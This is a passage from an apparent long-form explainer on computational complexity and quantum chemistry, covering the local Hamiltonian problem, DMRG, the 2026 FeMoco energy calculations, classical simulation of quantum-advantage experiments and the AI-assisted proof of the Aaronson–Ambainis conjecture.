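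Alexei Kitaev proved in 1999 that the local Hamiltonian problem is QMA-complete, even if each term involves at most five particles. Later work lowered that limit to two. Kitaev's proof follows the same plan as Cook's proof for SAT. It starts from any quantum computation that checks evidence, and constructs a Hamiltonian that has a low-energy state exactly when some evidence makes the computation output yes.

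Cook's formula compares each step of the computation with the next, a few bits at a time. This fails with quantum states, because two entangled states can look identical in every small group of particles and still differ as a whole. Kitaev got around this with an idea from Richard Feynman. The particles hold all the steps of the computation at once, in a single quantum state, together with a clock that labels the steps. A term can then check a given step by acting on only part of the clock and the one or two particles that change at that step.

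Every problem in NP is also in QMA. So if P ≠ NP, no ordinary computer can solve every instance of the local Hamiltonian problem in polynomial time. Most theorists think quantum computers cannot either, but this depends on the stronger assumption that QMA contains problems that quantum computers cannot solve in polynomial time.

In 2007 Dorit Aharonov, Daniel Gottesman, Sandy Irani and Julia Kempe showed that the problem remains QMA-complete for particles on a line that interact only with their neighbours, if each particle has 12 possible states instead of two. This was surprising because the version without quantum effects is easy. A program can work along the line, recording the lowest energy so far for each state of the latest particle. For 100 particles with 12 states each, this takes about 14,000 comparisons.

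Physics also gives a reason to doubt that such hard cases are common in nature. Cooling is a quantum process, which a quantum computer could simulate efficiently. So if a quantum computer would need exponential time to find a material's ground state, the material should not reach that state by cooling either. Knowing the ground state would then be of little help in predicting how the material behaves in a laboratory.

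### Matrix product states and the area law

Many materials have an energy gap, a fixed difference between the lowest energy and the next lowest. Matthew Hastings proved in 2007 that if a line of particles has local interactions and a gap that does not shrink as the line grows, then in the lowest-energy state the entanglement between the two sides of any cut stays below a fixed limit. Physicists call this an area law, because the entanglement depends on the boundary between two regions rather than their volume. On a line, the boundary is a single point. In most quantum states, entanglement grows in proportion to the number of particles on the smaller side of the cut. Hastings's theorem does not apply to the QMA-complete instances, because their gaps shrink as the line gets longer.

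A state with low entanglement has a much shorter description called a matrix product state, the simplest kind of tensor network. Each spin gets two matrices (tables of numbers), one for up and one for down. The amplitude of an arrangement is the product, in order, of the matrices that match each spin's direction. The first spin's matrices are single rows and the last spin's are single columns, so the product is one number.

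Suppose a line of spins is in an entangled state where measurement finds them either all up or all down, with equal probability. We can describe this state with the following matrices:

- Up is the row (1, 0) for the first spin, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) for each middle spin, and the column (1, 0) for the last.
- Down is the row (0, 1) for the first spin, the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) for each middle spin, and the column (0, 1) for the last.

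The product is 1 if all the spins are up or all are down, and 0 if any two neighbours differ. Dividing each product by √2 makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The number of rows and columns in the largest matrices is the bond dimension, D. A bond dimension of 1 allows no entanglement, and larger values allow more. A general state of 100 spins needs 2^100 amplitudes, or about 10^30. A matrix product state with a bond dimension of 100 needs only 100 × 2 × 100 × 100 numbers, or about two million, which fit in about 16 megabytes. For a gapped line, the bond dimension required for a given accuracy grows at most polynomially with the length.

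The usual way to find the matrices is the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), which Steven White introduced in 1992. DMRG starts from a guess and sweeps back and forth along the line. At each step it adjusts the matrices for one or two particles to lower the energy, holding the rest fixed. The time for a sweep grows roughly as the cube of the bond dimension D, so doubling D makes a sweep take about eight times as long.

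DMRG works very well in practice, but it can get stuck at an energy above the true minimum. Norbert Schuch, Ignacio Cirac and Frank Verstraete showed in 2008 that finding the ground state can be NP-hard even for lines of particles whose ground states are matrix product states of modest size. Similarly, in resolution, a short refutation may exist but be hard to find.

A fixed gap also removes this difficulty. In 2013 Zeph Landau, Umesh Vazirani and Thomas Vidick gave a randomised algorithm that provably finds a close approximation to the ground state of any gapped line in polynomial time. It extends the line one particle at a time and keeps a limited list of candidate states for the part it has covered. They used the gap to prove that the algorithm can repeatedly shorten this list without losing every good candidate. The proof relies on no unproved assumption, though the exponent in the running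 time depends on the size of the gap.

These theorems do not cover molecules, because the electrons in a molecule do not sit on a line and they interact over long distances. Chemists still use DMRG for molecules by arranging the orbitals (the places that electrons can occupy) in a row and raising the bond dimension until the computed energy stops changing.

### FeMoco as a test case

FeMoco, the iron-molybdenum cofactor, is the part of the enzyme nitrogenase where certain soil bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Its core has seven iron atoms, nine sulphur atoms, one molybdenum and one carbon. Each iron atom has four or five unpaired electrons, and the behaviour of each electron depends on the others.

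FeMoco's role in quantum computing goes back to a paper published online in 2016, in which Markus Reiher and colleagues estimated how long a quantum computer would take to find the ground-state energy of a 54-orbital model of the molecule. Garnet Chan, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, writes in *The FeMo-cofactor and classical and quantum computing* (Quantum Frontiers, 2026) that his group found a laptop could solve this model in a few hours with standard methods. The model needed 108 qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits, and in the worst case no ordinary computer could store the state of that many qubits. But the model's ground state had none of the unpaired electrons that make the real molecule difficult.

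In 2019 Chan's group published a harder model, with 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, and estimates of quantum running times have usually used it since. Each orbital can hold one electron with spin up and one with spin down, and the molecule has three more spin-up electrons than spin-down ones. There are about 4 × 10^35 ways to place the electrons under these rules, and the ground state may have a nonzero amplitude for each one.

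The goal was chemical accuracy, an error of at most about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), or 0.0016 hartrees. The total energy of the model is about −22,140 hartrees, so the result had to be accurate to about one part in 14 million. Earlier DMRG calculations had errors of around 63 kcal/mol.

### The calculation of January 2026

*Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined DMRG with a method called coupled cluster, which starts from one simple arrangement of the electrons and adds corrections for moving one electron, then two at once, then three, and so on. For any fixed limit on how many electrons move at once, its running time grows polynomially with the size of the molecule. DMRG works poorly when entanglement is high, and coupled cluster works poorly when the starting arrangement is far from the ground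 state, so agreement between them is good evidence that both are right.

The main difficulty was choosing the starting arrangement. There are 35 ways to assign up and down spins to the iron atoms. For each of these, there are 18 ways to choose which iron atoms hold an extra electron and 5 × 5 × 5 ways to place the three extra electrons in orbitals, which gives 35 × 18 × 125 = 78,750 arrangements. Zhai and colleagues ran a method that takes little compute from each one and kept the best 24 for each spin pattern, 840 in total. They ranked these with coupled cluster at increasingly high levels until three candidates remained. These have the same energy to within chemical accuracy, so the calculation does not show which is the true ground state.

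They also let spin-up and spin-down electrons use differently shaped orbitals, which earlier DMRG work on such molecules had not done. This reduces the entanglement that the matrices must represent, and lowered the energy substantially at the same bond dimension. Using different orbitals breaks an exact symmetry of the molecule, but the resulting error should be smaller than 1 kcal/mol.

Both methods relied on extrapolation for their final energies. A DMRG energy is never below the true minimum, and the largest run, with a bond dimension of 18,000, was almost 9 kcal/mol above the estimated minimum. Zhai and colleagues fitted a curve to the energies at 12 smaller bond dimensions and extended it to where it levels off, at −22,140.4101 hartrees. With coupled cluster, they could include moves of four electrons at once only in reduced models of up to 54 orbitals. They extrapolated these results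 to the full model and added an estimate for moves of five or more electrons, scaled up from a cluster with two iron atoms. This gave −22,140.4111 hartrees.

The two values differ by about 0.6 kcal/mol. No theory guarantees that the curves continue as fitted, so Zhai and colleagues also give a more cautious range of ±1.25 kcal/mol, slightly wider than chemical accuracy. DMRG strictly guarantees only that the true energy is no higher than the value from the largest run.

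It matters that two methods agree, because DMRG can appear to have converged when it has not. In *The Price of Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry*, Koh, Gratsea and colleagues (2026) examined 26 benchmark instances, including models of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. For two of the P450 models, they found energies about 20 and 14 kcal/mol below the published DMRG values. In one of these, two runs with a bond dimension of 4,000 both met the usual convergence test, yet their energies differed by 20 kcal/mol. A run with a better starting point reached the lower energy with a bond dimension of only 512. A chemist who saw only the higher energy might have concluded that the molecule was too entangled for DMRG, when the problem was the starting point.

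Zhai and colleagues attribute their success to understanding the structure of FeMoco's low-energy states. The molecule has many competing states, each fairly simple, so the problem becomes ranking them by energy. Chemists had feared that the ground state was a complicated mixture of many electron arrangements, with no single arrangement close to it. Chan concludes that we should not assume worst-case complexity for physical problems.

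### What a quantum computer would need

The standard quantum method for finding ground-state energies is phase estimation. It takes a starting state and returns the ground-state energy with a probability equal to the square of that state's overlap with the ground state. The overlap ranges from 0 for entirely different states to 1 for identical ones. A poor starting state may therefore require many repetitions, and finding a good one is NP-hard in general.

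Chan led the study *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022), and his co-authors included quantum computing researchers at Google and Amazon. They argued that an exponential advantage requires two things to be true of typical molecules. The computation needed by the best ordinary methods must grow exponentially with the size of the molecule, and preparing a good starting state must take exponentially less computation than solving the problem by those methods.

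They tested the second condition on clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms. For the simplest kind of starting state, the squared overlap fell exponentially across the series, to about 10^−7 for FeMoco, so a quantum computer would have to repeat its run about ten million times. They also tried starting from the ground state of an easy Hamiltonian and slowly changing that Hamiltonian into the real one, which can produce the real ground state. In a small model with two iron atoms, the time required varied by a factor of 100 million depending on the starting Hamiltonian. To make the process fast, the starting Hamiltonian had to include the interactions among 20 of the model's 24 qubits, which made it nearly as hard to solve as the full problem.

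On the first condition, they found several cases where ordinary methods scale well. For chain-shaped hydrocarbon molecules, a version of coupled cluster took time roughly proportional to the length of the chain, and the error per carbon atom stayed constant. They concluded that evidence for an exponential advantage across chemistry had yet to be found, but they did not claim to have disproved such an advantage. A smaller speed-up could still be useful.

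The 2026 calculation strengthens their point about starting states. After ranking the candidates, Zhai and colleagues had a simple starting state with an overlap of about 0.45 with the low-energy states. A quantum computer would then need only a few repetitions. But they found that state on ordinary computers, where finding it was also the main obstacle to solving the problem.

### Comparing the costs

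A quantum computer might be cheaper to use even without an exponential advantage. Koh and colleagues measured or projected the work an ordinary computer would need for seven of their benchmark systems, using a method that builds up a list of the most important electron arrangements. They also estimated the running time on a future quantum computer that corrects its own errors. Dividing the cost of the ordinary computation by the quantum running time gives a break-even price per hour of quantum computing, above which the ordinary computer is cheaper.

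They assumed that a quantum computer costs $7,000 an hour and one core of an ordinary processor about 4 cents an hour. At those prices, an hour of quantum computing must replace about 170,000 core-hours to pay for itself. The quantum price is optimistic because it is the current rate for a machine with 36 qubits, and these calculations need millions of physical qubits.

| System | Orbitals | Estimated quantum running time (days) | Break-even price per hour |
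|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms | 36 | 1.04 | about $170 |
| FeMoco | 76 | 1.38 | $721 to $12,114 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, smaller model | 100 | 4.80 | about $0.11 |
| Ruthenium catalyst, larger model | 150 | 8.70 | up to $1,388 |

Ordinary computers were cheaper for six of the seven systems, and the result for the seventh, FeMoco, was undecided. A model's size was a poor guide to its difficulty. The iron-sulphur cluster has about a third as many orbitals as the smaller ruthenium model, but its break-even price is about 1,500 times as high.

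For FeMoco, whether quantum or classical computing is cheaper depends on how much extrapolation one accepts. At these prices, 1.38 days of quantum computing would cost about $232,000. Zhai and colleagues used about 2.8 million core-hours for the DMRG part of their estimate, which would cost about $114,000. But they calculated that DMRG would need about 4 billion core-hours to get within 1 kcal/mol without extrapolation, which would cost about $168 million. Chan acknowledges that quantum algorithms have an advantage here, because their error is known if they start from a good state.

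Ordinary methods are also still improving. In November 2026 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for scientific supercomputing, for a FeMoco calculation on two of the world's fastest computers (Swayne, *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize*, 2026). The calculation took 105 minutes, about a fifth of the best projected quantum running time, according to Anhui News' *USTC Joint Team Wins Supercomputing Award* (2026). Koh and colleagues estimate that it used about 1.4 million core-hours, half as many as the January DMRG runs, although the processors differ.

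Part of the method was QiankunNet, a neural network that represents the quantum state using the transformer design found in language models. *Transformer-Based Neural Networks Backflow for Strongly Correlated Electronic Structure* (2025) reports an earlier test on a cluster with two iron atoms, in which QiankunNet came within about 0.3 kcal/mol of a very accurate DMRG energy.

### Larger and more realistic models

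The 76-orbital model is a simplification that leaves out many orbitals and treats the surrounding protein as a uniform background and the atoms as motionless. Zhai and colleagues also studied a model with 404 orbitals, but could run only a low level of coupled cluster on it. At that level, the states' relative energies are uncertain by about 5 kcal/mol, while the two lowest spin patterns are only about 1.6 kcal/mol apart. The same families of states still had the lowest energies, so the smaller model's general result seems to hold, but nobody has calculated the energy of the larger model to chemical accuracy.

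The calculation also covers only FeMoco's resting state, before it starts to react with nitrogen. Chemists think the reaction has about eight intermediate steps, and they need the energy differences between these steps more than the total energy of any one. Daniel Suess, a chemist who studies nitrogenase, says in Quanta Magazine's *Key Chemistry Question Answered, No Quantum Computer Required* (2026) that the field is "not even close" to a full description of the reaction, though he finds the method promising. The Gordon Bell team has since extended its calculations to some of the intermediates, according to 赵's *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (2026).

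James Whitfield, a quantum computing theorist, objects that twenty years of effort can solve almost any single system, and that solving one molecule does not show that the method will work on others. The criticism is fair, because the solution relied heavily on knowledge of iron-sulphur chemistry. Chan replies that a similar strategy has worked for clusters with two, four and eight metal atoms, and that FeMoco already has more transition-metal atoms than any other enzyme cofactor. Exponential scaling matters only if the molecules keep getting larger, and in this family they don't. Materials can be much larger, but Chan points out that recent calculations on a standard two-dimensional model of electrons in solids have not become exponentially harder with size.

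In *Faster quantum chemistry simulations on a quantum computer with improved tensor factorization*, Caesura, Cortes and colleagues (2026), from the quantum computing company PsiQuantum and the drug maker Boehringer Ingelheim, argue that ordinary computers cannot adequately calculate how drugs interact with P450. Because the atoms keep moving, such work often requires around a million separate energies, each computed in seconds or less. Koh and colleagues' P450 result does not address this problem because it covers only a single energy. But quantum computers would not meet the requirement soon either. At the 0.87 days per energy that Koh and colleagues estimate for P450, one machine would need more than 2,000 years to compute a million energies. Caesura and colleagues reduce the estimated running time on PsiQuantum's type of hardware by a factor of more than 200, but say that further reductions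 are still necessary.

Whitfield thinks quantum computers are more likely to have an advantage in simulating how a quantum system changes over time than in calculating ground-state energies, which he never expected to be their best use.

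## Quantum circuits: which ones an ordinary computer can simulate

Whitfield's preferred use for quantum computers, following how a quantum system changes over time, amounts to running a quantum circuit, which is a sequence of small operations called gates. Nobody knows how to simulate every circuit on an ordinary computer without taking exponential time, but several large families of circuits are easy to simulate, each for a different reason. Programmers have used this to overturn some of the best-known claims that a quantum computer had done something no ordinary computer could.

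A qubit gives either 0 or 1 when measured, just as a spin points up or down. The state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for each string of n zeros and ones. Four common gates change them as follows:

- H, the Hadamard gate, turns a qubit that is certain to be 0 into one that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.
- CNOT flips one qubit if another is 1.
- CZ reverses the sign of the amplitude of every string in which both its qubits are 1.
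- T multiplies the amplitude of every string in which its qubit is 1 by a complex number that turns it through an eighth of a circle.

The gates H, CNOT and T are enough to approximate any quantum circuit. The obvious way to simulate a circuit is to store every amplitude and update them all at each gate, but each additional qubit doubles the memory needed. In 2019 a Google team used this method for up to 43 qubits, with about 100,000 processor cores and 250 terabytes of memory, according to *Quantum Advantage* (Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues, 2026).

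### Clifford circuits and magic

H, CNOT and CZ are Clifford gates. In 1998 Daniel Gottesman published a theorem, which he credited to Emanuel Knill, that an ordinary computer can simulate in polynomial time any circuit made only of Clifford gates. The program keeps a list of operations that would leave the state unchanged, instead of storing the state's amplitudes. These operations are built from X, which flips a qubit, and Z, which reverses the sign of the amplitude when the qubit is 1.

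When two qubits are both 0, applying Z to either one leaves their state unchanged. No other state is unchanged by both operations, so the list "Z on the first" and "Z on the second" identifies this state. Applying H to the first qubit exchanges the roles of X and Z there, so the list becomes "X on the first" and "Z on the second". CNOT then flips the second qubit if the first is 1, which changes the list to "X on both" and "Z on both". The state is now an equal combination of 00 and 11. Both operations on the list leave it unchanged, because X on both flips the two qubits, exchanging 00 and 11, and Z on both reverses the sign of 11 twice.

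For n qubits, the list always has n entries, however entangled the state is. Suppose we apply H to each of 100 qubits, then toss a coin for each of the 4,950 pairs and apply CZ on heads. The two halves of the qubits are then almost as entangled as they can be. A matrix product state, the compressed description that works for low entanglement, would typically need a bond dimension near 2^50, or about 10^15. The list has only 100 entries, one for each qubit, of the form "X on this qubit and Z on every qubit paired with it by a CZ", and takes up about 2.5 kilobytes.

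T gates can make this method impractical, because a T gate can turn X into a sum of two operations. After t such gates, there may be 2^t terms to track. Ten T gates give at most 1,024 terms, but 100 can give about 10^30. Physicists call the property that T gates add "magic". A circuit with little magic is still easy to simulate, and the running time stays polynomial if the number of T gates grows no faster than log n.

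### Free fermions and low entanglement

Fermions are particles, such as electrons, that cannot share the same state. A line of qubits can record which sites hold a fermion, and some two-qubit gates, called matchgates, then describe fermions that move without interacting. To simulate a circuit of matchgates between neighbouring qubits, a program needs to track only a table with 2n rows and 2n columns for n qubits, or 40,000 numbers for 100 qubits. Such circuits can produce large amounts of both entanglement and magic, so neither matrix product states nor Clifford methods would explain why they are easy to simulate.

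Waghmare, Strelchuk and Subramanian (2026), in *Complex Quantum Dynamics Versus Classical Simulability of Noisy Random Circuits*, point out that matchgates can perform any quantum computation once a gate that swaps neighbouring qubits is added. Exchanging two fermions reverses the sign of the amplitude. A plain swap omits this sign change, and the omission has the same effect as an interaction between the fermions.

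Tensor networks can efficiently simulate circuits that create little entanglement, including short circuits and ones with weak gates. The time grows as the cube of the bond dimension for qubits on a line, but can grow as the thirteenth power on a square grid, because the links between qubits form loops. Belief propagation reduces this time by summarising everything beyond each link in a short message. Neighbouring parts of the network exchange these messages until the messages stop changing. The method is exact when the links form a tree, and often accurate when loops are long or have little effect.

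### Noise and Pauli propagation

Noise makes a quantum computer's output less accurate but easier for an ordinary computer to simulate. A simulation method called Pauli propagation starts from the quantity the experimenter measures at the end and works backwards through the circuit, writing it as a sum of products of X and Z operations. Clifford gates turn each term into a single term, while T gates can split a term in two.

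Suppose noise replaces each qubit with a random one 1% of the time in every layer of gates. Each layer then multiplies the size of a term that involves 30 qubits by 0.99^30, or about 0.74. If the term still involves 30 qubits in each of 20 layers, it ends up at about 0.2% of its original size. A program can therefore drop the terms that involve many qubits and keep the rest.

*Complexity of tensor network simulation for noisy quantum circuits* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that such methods can efficiently sample the output of typical random circuits with this kind of noise. It adds a proof that works for every circuit on a line of qubits, not just typical ones. The paper's method simulates the circuit exactly for a number of layers proportional to log n, then outputs random strings, because by then noise has erased almost all the information.

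These theorems assume a fixed noise level and a growing circuit, and their constants may be too large for practical use. Waghmare and colleagues note that nobody has proved whether most of the short, noisy circuits that today's machines run are easy or hard to simulate.

### Why no single measure marks the boundary

A circuit is hard to simulate only if all of these methods fail on it. Tensor networks fail on the 100-qubit Clifford circuit, but it is still easy to simulate, as are matchgate circuits with high entanglement and magic. Even if all known methods fail on a circuit, an undiscovered one may simulate it easily. A proof that ordinary computers cannot simulate quantum circuits efficiently would also show that they cannot efficiently count the solutions of a SAT formula, and nobody has proved that yet.

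Experimenters sometimes cite high magic, or the rapid spread of a disturbance through the qubits, as evidence that a circuit is hard to simulate. Waghmare and colleagues tested this on two families of noisy circuits and found that such evidence can be misleading. Magic can remain detectable after simulation has become easy, and it can disappear while no known method can simulate the circuit efficiently. This happens because these measures depend on the fourth powers of the terms in the state, whereas the amount of computation needed for simulation depends mainly on their squares. If noise halves a term, its square falls to a quarter of its original value and its fourth power to a sixteenth.

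Deciding whether a state has any magic can also be very hard. Noise can leave qubits in a mixed state, meaning one of several states with known probabilities. A mixed state has no magic if some mixture of states from Clifford circuits reproduces it. In *The unbearable hardness of deciding about magic* (February 2026), Leone, Eisert and Oliviero showed that telling such states from slightly different ones takes about 2^(n²) steps for n qubits in the worst case, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is true. With a trillion steps, a 2ⁿ method can handle 39 qubits but a 2^(n²) method only six. The problem is about as hard if the mixture may also include states made with a few T gates, which are still easy to simulate.

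Eight months later, the refutation of ETH removed the support for this bound, but the reduction behind the bound, which starts from 3-SAT formulas with about n² variables, is still valid. The theorem rules out 2^(n^(2−η)) steps for any η above 0, which allows a small loss in the exponent. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues proposed to replace ETH, supports bounds of this kind, so it should give almost the same result.

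### Google's random circuits

Five well-known experiments show how claims of quantum advantage have fared:

| Experiment | Qubits | Original claim | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's random circuits, 2019 | 53 | 200 seconds of work would take a million ordinary processor cores 10,000 years | Overturned |
| IBM's model of a magnet, 2023 | 127 | Outperformed the leading classical methods | Overturned for short circuits; correct answers partly unknown for the longest |
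| D-Wave's spin glasses, 2025 | Chips with 1,222 and 5,627 | The largest cases would take a supercomputer millions of years | Many smaller cases matched, the largest not |
| Google's Quantum Echoes, 2025 | 65 | Over 13,000 times faster than a supercomputer | Still standing |
| IBM and partners, July 2026 | 70 error-checked qubits in one experiment | Reliable results beyond classical methods | Too recent for a firm verdict |

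In 2019 Google's chip had to produce strings of 53 zeros and ones with the probabilities set by a random circuit. The score is the average of the circuit's ideal probabilities for the strings the chip produced, multiplied by 2^53, minus 1. A perfect machine scores about 1 and random guessing scores 0. Google estimated that the chip scored about 0.002 on its largest circuits. Google inferred this from simpler circuits because it expected computing the ideal probabilities for the largest ones to take millions of years.

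Such a low score made the task easier for ordinary computers, which only had to match it. Kshetrimayum and colleagues describe how the estimated time fell as researchers found better orders for combining the parts of a tensor network. One team projected a time of 195 days on the Summit supercomputer. Another produced a million strings in about five days, but the strings were not independent.

In 2021 that group cut eight links in the network. Each cut reduced the computation needed and halved the score, leaving it at about 1/256, or 0.004, which was still higher than Google's. The group produced a million independent strings in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors. In 2024 a Chinese team did the task seven times faster than Google's chip, using 1,432 graphics processors.

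### IBM's 127-qubit experiment

IBM's 2023 experiment modelled a magnet kicked at regular intervals. At some kick strengths, the circuit contained only Clifford gates, so the researchers could check those results exactly. At other strengths, they corrected for noise by running the circuit at several noise levels and extrapolating to zero noise. For the longest circuit, with 20 steps, they estimated that an exact matrix product state would need a bond dimension of about 10^13.

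That estimate applied to a method that was poorly suited to the chip. IBM had arranged the qubits so sparsely that their connections form no short loops, which is close to ideal for belief propagation. Joseph Tindall and colleagues used a tensor network with the same layout and reproduced the average magnetisation after five steps on a laptop in under ten seconds, with an error of about 10^−14. Another group needed about two seconds. Kshetrimayum and colleagues have a stake in this, since three of the four helped write the reply reporting the two-second simulation and all four work at Multiverse Computing, which develops tensor network software. But exact calculations confirm the results for the short circuits.

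For 20 steps, no exact results exist at most kick strengths. The classical methods agree when the kick is weak, but at intermediate strengths they disagree with one another and some disagree with IBM's chip. Nobody knows which answer is correct, so the experiment cannot show an advantage there either.

### D-Wave's spin glasses

D-Wave's machines start with a simple magnetic system and, without using gates, turn it into a spin glass within a few nanoseconds. The researchers then measure how strongly the spins are correlated. D-Wave compared its results with matrix product state simulations of small systems and found that the required bond dimension grew exponentially. Extrapolating to the largest systems, it estimated that the calculation would need 700 petabytes of storage and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

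Tindall and colleagues replied with tensor networks that matched the two- and three-dimensional layouts of the spins. For a fixed duration, the running time grew in proportion to the number of spins. They got smaller errors than D-Wave's machine on two layouts and similar errors on a third, and simulated systems of more than 300 spins. D-Wave's researchers countered that these methods struggle when interactions have equal strength and differ only in sign, and that they do not clearly extend to highly connected layouts called bicliques.

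Two replies in 2026 addressed the bicliques. Dries Sels used a simplified model of the dynamics to reproduce some of their overall statistics with little computation. In *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo*, Wiersema (2026) used a formula with adjustable numbers that gives the amplitude of any arrangement of spins, so the program never stores all the amplitudes. The program samples arrangements at random to work out how those numbers should change over time.

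In September 2026 Wiersema, who co-wrote D-Wave's original paper, reported that his results had errors similar to the machine's on the layouts and sizes where he could check the answer. He had the most trouble with larger systems in one of the three-dimensional layouts. On a biclique of 72 spins, where no exact answer was available, his result differed from D-Wave's by about 7.6%.

His calculations took hundreds of hours on graphics processors, while D-Wave's machine took seconds. His method's running time grows as the sixth power of the number of spins, so doubling the system makes it 64 times as long, and the method still can't simulate the largest systems. This growth is polynomial, but nobody has proved that the formula stays accurate as systems get larger. Still, the evidence no longer supports D-Wave's claim that ordinary methods need exponential resources for all of these tasks.

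### Quantum Echoes

In Google's 2025 experiment, the chip ran a random circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured a different qubit. Without the disturbance, the backward run would cancel the forward run. The disturbance's effect spreads through the chip, and the result depends on the details of the circuit. Google's hardest version, the second-order echo, repeated the sequence before the final measurement. The result is a single number that another quantum computer could check, unlike the random strings produced in Google's 2019 experiment.

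Google had not tried belief propagation, the method that had worked against IBM's and D-Wave's claims. In April 2026 its researchers tested it in *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, 2026). With moderate computing resources, the method already failed on circuits of 23 qubits. It worked on up to 28 qubits when they replaced the strongly entangling gates with weakly entangling ones, so the failure came from entanglement rather than a faulty program. They concluded that belief propagation would need more computation than an exact calculation, which Google had already found infeasible. This is good evidence that one family of methods cannot simulate the experiment, though it comes from the company whose claim it supports.

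In *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC(1) in 1D*, Lewis, Mele and colleagues (2026) proved in November that an ordinary computer can estimate first-order echoes, a simpler kind, in polynomial time for random circuits on a line. On average, the disturbance leaves distant qubits untouched and thoroughly scrambles nearby ones, so the algorithm tracks details only in a window between them, whose width grows as log n. In tests it handled 512 qubits with 768 T gates, which is far too many T gates for methods that rely on low magic.

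Google measured second-order echoes on a two-dimensional chip, which the result does not cover. Lewis and colleagues, several of them also at Google, write that experts widely believe these echoes are hard to simulate with known methods, but that no proof exists. In early December 2026, Quantum Echoes was the strongest of the older claims that nobody had matched with an ordinary computer.

### IBM's claims of July 2026

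IBM and its partners published three claims on 30 July 2026, summarised in IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*. The claims focus on how to trust a result that no ordinary computer can check. One experiment, with the University of Chicago, used 70 logical qubits, each encoded so that some errors can be detected. The team first ran a Clifford circuit, which an ordinary computer can simulate, then added T gates while keeping the same error checks.

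The team cut the effective error per gate by about a factor of ten by discarding runs that failed the checks. The checks also let the team guarantee a minimum accuracy for the hard circuit, where Google in 2019 had to extrapolate. The claim that ordinary computers cannot do the same task still rests on unproved assumptions similar to those for random circuits. The new claims have had only four months of scrutiny, and IBM's 2023 claim also looked strong until programmers tried methods suited to the chip.

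### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Theorists have also asked which kinds of problem could give a quantum computer an exponential advantage. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring works by finding how often a function repeats, and almost no random input has such a pattern. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, for yes-or-no questions, an exponential advantage requires this kind of structure. Turturean (2026) proved it in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

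The theorem is about how many times an algorithm must read its input. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. An ordinary query opens one box, while a quantum query can act on many boxes at once without revealing everything inside them. The model counts only queries and ignores all other computation.

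Earlier work showed that the probability of a quantum algorithm answering yes after T queries is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. For example, a quantum computer needs only one query to find out whether two bits x and y differ, while an ordinary computer needs two. The quantum computer's probability of answering yes is x + y − 2xy, a polynomial of degree two that equals 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

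The influence of a bit is the average squared change in this probability when it flips. Turturean proved that if the probability has variance v over random inputs and the polynomial has degree d, then at least one bit has influence at least (v/d)^7. A low-degree polynomial therefore cannot vary a lot while depending only slightly on each of many bits. A majority vote among n bits does both, but its degree is close to n.

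An ordinary computer can use this to imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the remaining polynomial is nearly constant. The bits' influences add up to at most 2T, and each read lowers that total on average, so the process soon stops for most inputs. To estimate the probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, the computer needs at most (4T)^8 / (ε^14 × δ^8) reads.

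This bound is polynomial but enormous. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both 0.1, it allows about 7 × 10^34 reads. It rules out exponential savings on most random inputs as problems grow, but it doesn't rule out large savings on inputs of practical size. The theorem doesn't depend on any assumption about P and NP.

The conjecture had been open since 2008, and a proof announced in 2019 turned out to be wrong. Turturean works at the startup Physical Superintelligence, whose research system ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. According to Swayne, the system found a complete proof on the third day of the run. The proof has a Lean version, and Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) wrote *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* to explain it to other experts. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) proves the result another way.

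The theorem does not rule out quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones, as Aaronson (2026) argues in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* against some commentators who thought it did. It has no effect on Shor's algorithm, whose input is far from random, or on simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally do not depend on queries. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a search problem where a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries even though the input is random.

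The theorem doesn't make random circuits easy to simulate either. Google's largest circuit in 2019 had only about 1,500 gates, so an ordinary computer can read its description almost instantly, but working out what the circuit does is difficult.

*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, many of them at Google, 2026) advises researchers to start from tasks where quantum computers have an advantage and look for practical problems that fit, because most real-world problems lack the necessary structure. It lists factoring and echo measurements among the tasks for which people can already generate specific hard instances. It puts ground-state energies in a less advanced group, for which researchers are still looking for such instances.

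## Training neural networks

Training produced both the language models that rewrote SAT solvers and the network that helped calculate FeMoco's energy. It is a search for numerical settings that make a neural network's outputs match a set of examples. This search is NP-hard in the worst case, even for a network with three nodes, yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of settings. Theorists can partly explain why training works despite this worst-case hardness, but they also know of very simple functions that the usual training method fails to learn.

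### Blum and Rivest's three-node network

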